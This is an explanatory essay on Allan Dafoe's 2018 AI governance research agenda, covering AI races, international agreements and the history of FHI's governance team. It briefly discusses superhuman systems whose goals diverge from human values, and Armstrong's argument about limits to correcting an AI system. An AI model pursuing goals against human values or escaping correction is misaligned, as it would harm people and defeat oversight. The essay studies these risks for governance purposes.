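Dafoe describes four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One is a totalitarian government that nobody can remove. Lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and automated persuasion could help rulers find and break up opposition, and autonomous weapons could let a dictator use force without the consent of soldiers, who have sometimes refused. Another is war between great powers. A state might attack a rival that it expected to gain a decisive advantage from AI, or automated systems might escalate a crisis faster than people could manage it.

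People might also build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values, which could end in extinction. Dafoe thinks this is much more likely if laboratories and countries are racing, since safety work takes time. Finally, even a world that avoided all these disasters could lose what it valued through competition, because each company or country would repeatedly have to choose between its aims and the wealth and power it needed to survive.

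Dafoe treats all these dangers as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A government can tax or regulate a factory that pollutes a river. But the harms from AI could be far larger and harder to predict, and they would cross borders and generations, so no government could deal with them alone. Dafoe concludes that the right institutions are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for addressing the risks. He thinks that without them it might take a technical miracle to come through safely.

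The claim that institutions are necessary is easier to accept than the claim that they are nearly sufficient. If nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe, institutions can only fund the search for a method and delay or forbid such systems in the meantime. Dafoe's conclusion therefore assumes institutions strong enough to restrain the most powerful states and companies. Institutions that strong could themselves become tyrannical, a danger he recognises and makes a subject for research.

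### Three clusters of questions

The agenda divides the research into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by comparing the field to planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to facts about building materials, such as the price and strength of steel. AI politics corresponds to the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan they might all accept.

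On the technical landscape, Dafoe asks whether outsiders could tell that a system was safe. If they could not, countries would struggle to check that others were keeping to a safety agreement. He also wants forecasts of AI progress that can be tested against later events. A good forecasting target is clear enough to prevent arguments about the result and uncertain enough to be informative. If every event on a list has less than a 1% chance of happening soon, forecasters learn little when none of them happens.

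Under AI politics, Dafoe asks when a government would take control of AI research or make it secret. He expects public opinion to matter, and gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. US intelligence already knew of Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade Americans that the launch was unimportant, but within months public alarm had changed US technology policy. A dramatic AI achievement might push governments into a race in the same way, even if their leaders did not want one.

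One concrete question about ideal governance is whether people could agree now to share the future wealth from AI. Companies and countries that do not yet know who will become rich may accept a promise that the eventual winner would refuse. FHI researchers later took up a similar idea in *The Windfall Clause*, which proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extraordinarily large profits. Dafoe admits that ideal governance is the least developed part of the agenda, and he mostly poses questions about it.

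### Races and agreements

Dafoe argues that competitors in an AI race have a reason to give up other things for speed, including safety, openness and democratic control, because much of the gain comes from being ahead of others. This is especially dangerous if safe AI requires great caution before a powerful system is used. A developer that waits may lose the advantage of going first, but going ahead without waiting exposes everyone to the risk.

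Dafoe suspects that a race is most dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, but he asks whether this holds in general and cites an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the rivals are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, leading laboratories should arguably keep their methods from spreading to competitors, which would mean giving up much of the openness then common in AI research.

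Countries can avoid or end a race by cooperating. Dafoe writes that cooperation often starts with norms, or rough shared understandings of what is unacceptable. A few countries then make treaties with more exact terms, and eventually institutions develop that can settle unclear cases and check compliance. He expects agreement to be easier when countries see the same danger, trust one another, know what counts as compliance and can check it quickly. It also helps if cheating brings little benefit, or brings it so slowly that others have time to respond.

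By these standards, AI seemed a difficult case. Compliance was hard to define and check, and a country that cheated might quickly gain a lot. Dafoe saw more hope in a shared fear of an unrestricted race and in relations between China and the West, which he thought were more cooperative than those between rivals in past arms races. The second hope already looked doubtful in 2018, since elsewhere in the agenda he describes the trade war between the United States and China as arguably motivated by competition over technology.

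He also describes four kinds of international agency, each more powerful than the one before:

- **Standards.** The agency sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means. Dafoe considers this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
- **Verification.** It also checks whether countries comply, and authorises other states to impose sanctions on those that do not. His models are the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
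- **Enforcement.** It has enough power to enforce the rules itself.
- **Control.** It develops the most dangerous AI itself and has a monopoly on it, much as some US officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

Dafoe wants researchers to study why the proposals of 1946 failed, along with the successful negotiations that led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Countries and companies would not want the verification agency's inspectors to learn their secrets. He therefore suggests finding out whether a machine's objectives can be separated from its capabilities, so that inspectors could examine the objectives without learning how the machine achieves them. Cheap surveillance might also help to verify a treaty, but the same technology could support the totalitarian government that he fears. Dafoe hopes that cryptography can reduce this conflict by letting inspectors search data for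 violations without reading everything else.

### Limits and reception

The agenda opens with six disclaimers, two of which affect how far it can guide research. Dafoe concentrates on extreme risks but says this does not necessarily mean they are likely, or even the most important. He chose them partly because his intended readers, including many in effective altruism, already prioritized extreme stakes. Because the agenda largely starts from the choice to focus on extreme risks, it is weak evidence that AI's largest dangers deserve more attention than its everyday harms.

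He also declines to say which questions should come first, because he thinks researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. His simplest advice is to pick the questions that most grab you and "start furiously working". This suits a new field with few people, but it gives little help to a funder choosing among dozens of projects. The agenda is not entirely neutral, however, since Dafoe calls international security potentially the most important part of AI politics and says it is imperative to look for ways out of a race.

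Early responses were favourable. In early September a weekly newsletter on AI alignment recommended the agenda even to people who planned to do technical work, though its editor found the document too long to summarise. The outside reviewer who had complained about Open Philanthropy's brief write-up thought Dafoe had introduced the field well, and liked his coverage of both present-day AI and more general future systems. Both readers already cared about the risks of advanced AI, so their approval is weak evidence of what political scientists thought of the agenda. Dafoe presented it to Oxford's politics department that October. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, later recorded Dafoe's sections on international security and ideal governance for its students.

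The same reviewer also doubted that this kind of work would help, believing that governments make useful policy on technical subjects only when leading experts agree, and that pressing governments to regulate AI could turn AI researchers against safety measures altogether. Dafoe's Sputnik example partly answers this, because it shows that governments sometimes act on a technology before experts want them to. If that happens with AI, it would be better to have sound policies ready. But the example doesn't show that researchers can persuade governments to adopt those policies.

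Some of what Dafoe wrote in 2018 is now out of date. He called scholarly attention to the AI revolution "negligible" and illustrated AI's limits by noting that it could not answer simple common-sense questions, which language models now handle routinely. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's newsletters were reporting a US executive order on AI and an AI safety bill in Illinois, so governments at least no longer neglect the subject. Funding may still be short, as Open Philanthropy (2025) was still arguing in November 2025 that AI safety and security needed more philanthropic support.

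### Other work from the summer

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) is about the paths civilisation might follow over the whole time it could exist. Two of the fourteen authors, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, worked at FHI. According to the paper, it grew out of a discussion at a September 2017 workshop in Sweden that Sandberg co-hosted. Sotala announced it in August 2018 in *New paper*, and the journal *Foresight* published it the following year.

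Baum and colleagues sorted possible futures into four types: civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through technology, or expands into space. They did not run an experiment or build a forecasting model. They found it unlikely that civilisation would stay much as it is into the distant future, and thought several versions of the other paths possible. They also concluded that some actions today may affect which path civilisation takes, though whether to pursue them depends on ethics as well as facts. These conclusions are cautious for a paper of such wide scope, and its main use is to give researchers a common set of categories. The paper also reached a wider audience through a BBC article, which Häggström (2019), another co-author, drew attention to that January.

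Armstrong posted two short arguments about AI safety online in late August or early September. In one, he asked whether a system that maximises a numerical goal must run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what people want once someone makes it a target. In his simple example, the designers know many things that people might value but not which of them matter. Armstrong showed that if the designers build this uncertainty into the goal, the system will act cautiously and not sacrifice everything to one measure. But as one reader pointed out, the system still has no reason to protect anything its designers forgot to include.

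Armstrong's other argument concerned corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction by people. He imagined situations in which anything the system did, even doing nothing, would change what people value, so they could not correct it based on their original values. If such situations are common, designers cannot simply tell a powerful system to be corrigible and expect it always to have an acceptable option.

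FHI may have published more that summer, since its lists of papers rarely give a month. One candidate is *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, by Owain Evans and others, which FHI's *Archived Papers* lists as the institute's second technical report of 2018.

### The governance team becomes independent

The research agenda came out in a busy year for FHI's governance team. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe counted more than ten publications and manuscripts, though this slightly overstates the year's output because it includes the 2017 survey of AI researchers. A report on malicious uses of AI received the most attention, with coverage in over 50 news outlets. Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI strategy and devised an index for comparing countries' potential in AI.

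Some of the work took up questions from the agenda. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled mathematically how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom considered whether some future technology could make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless the world was governed very differently. The outside reviewer read this as a case for something like a global police state, and thought Bostrom had said too little about the dangers of surveillance and cryptographic ways to limit them. Dafoe had raised both subjects in the agenda.

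By the end of the year, the team had five full-time researchers, two recent hires to manage its projects, and a network of affiliates in Europe and the United States. Dafoe was probably counting the affiliates when he spoke of almost a dozen people in an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. Besides its share of Open Philanthropy's award to FHI, the team had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute. It also changed its name from the Governance of AI Program to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe said was meant to signal its growth.

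Once the Centre became independent in 2021, it could recruit without the Faculty of Philosophy's permission, but FHI had lost its largest team.
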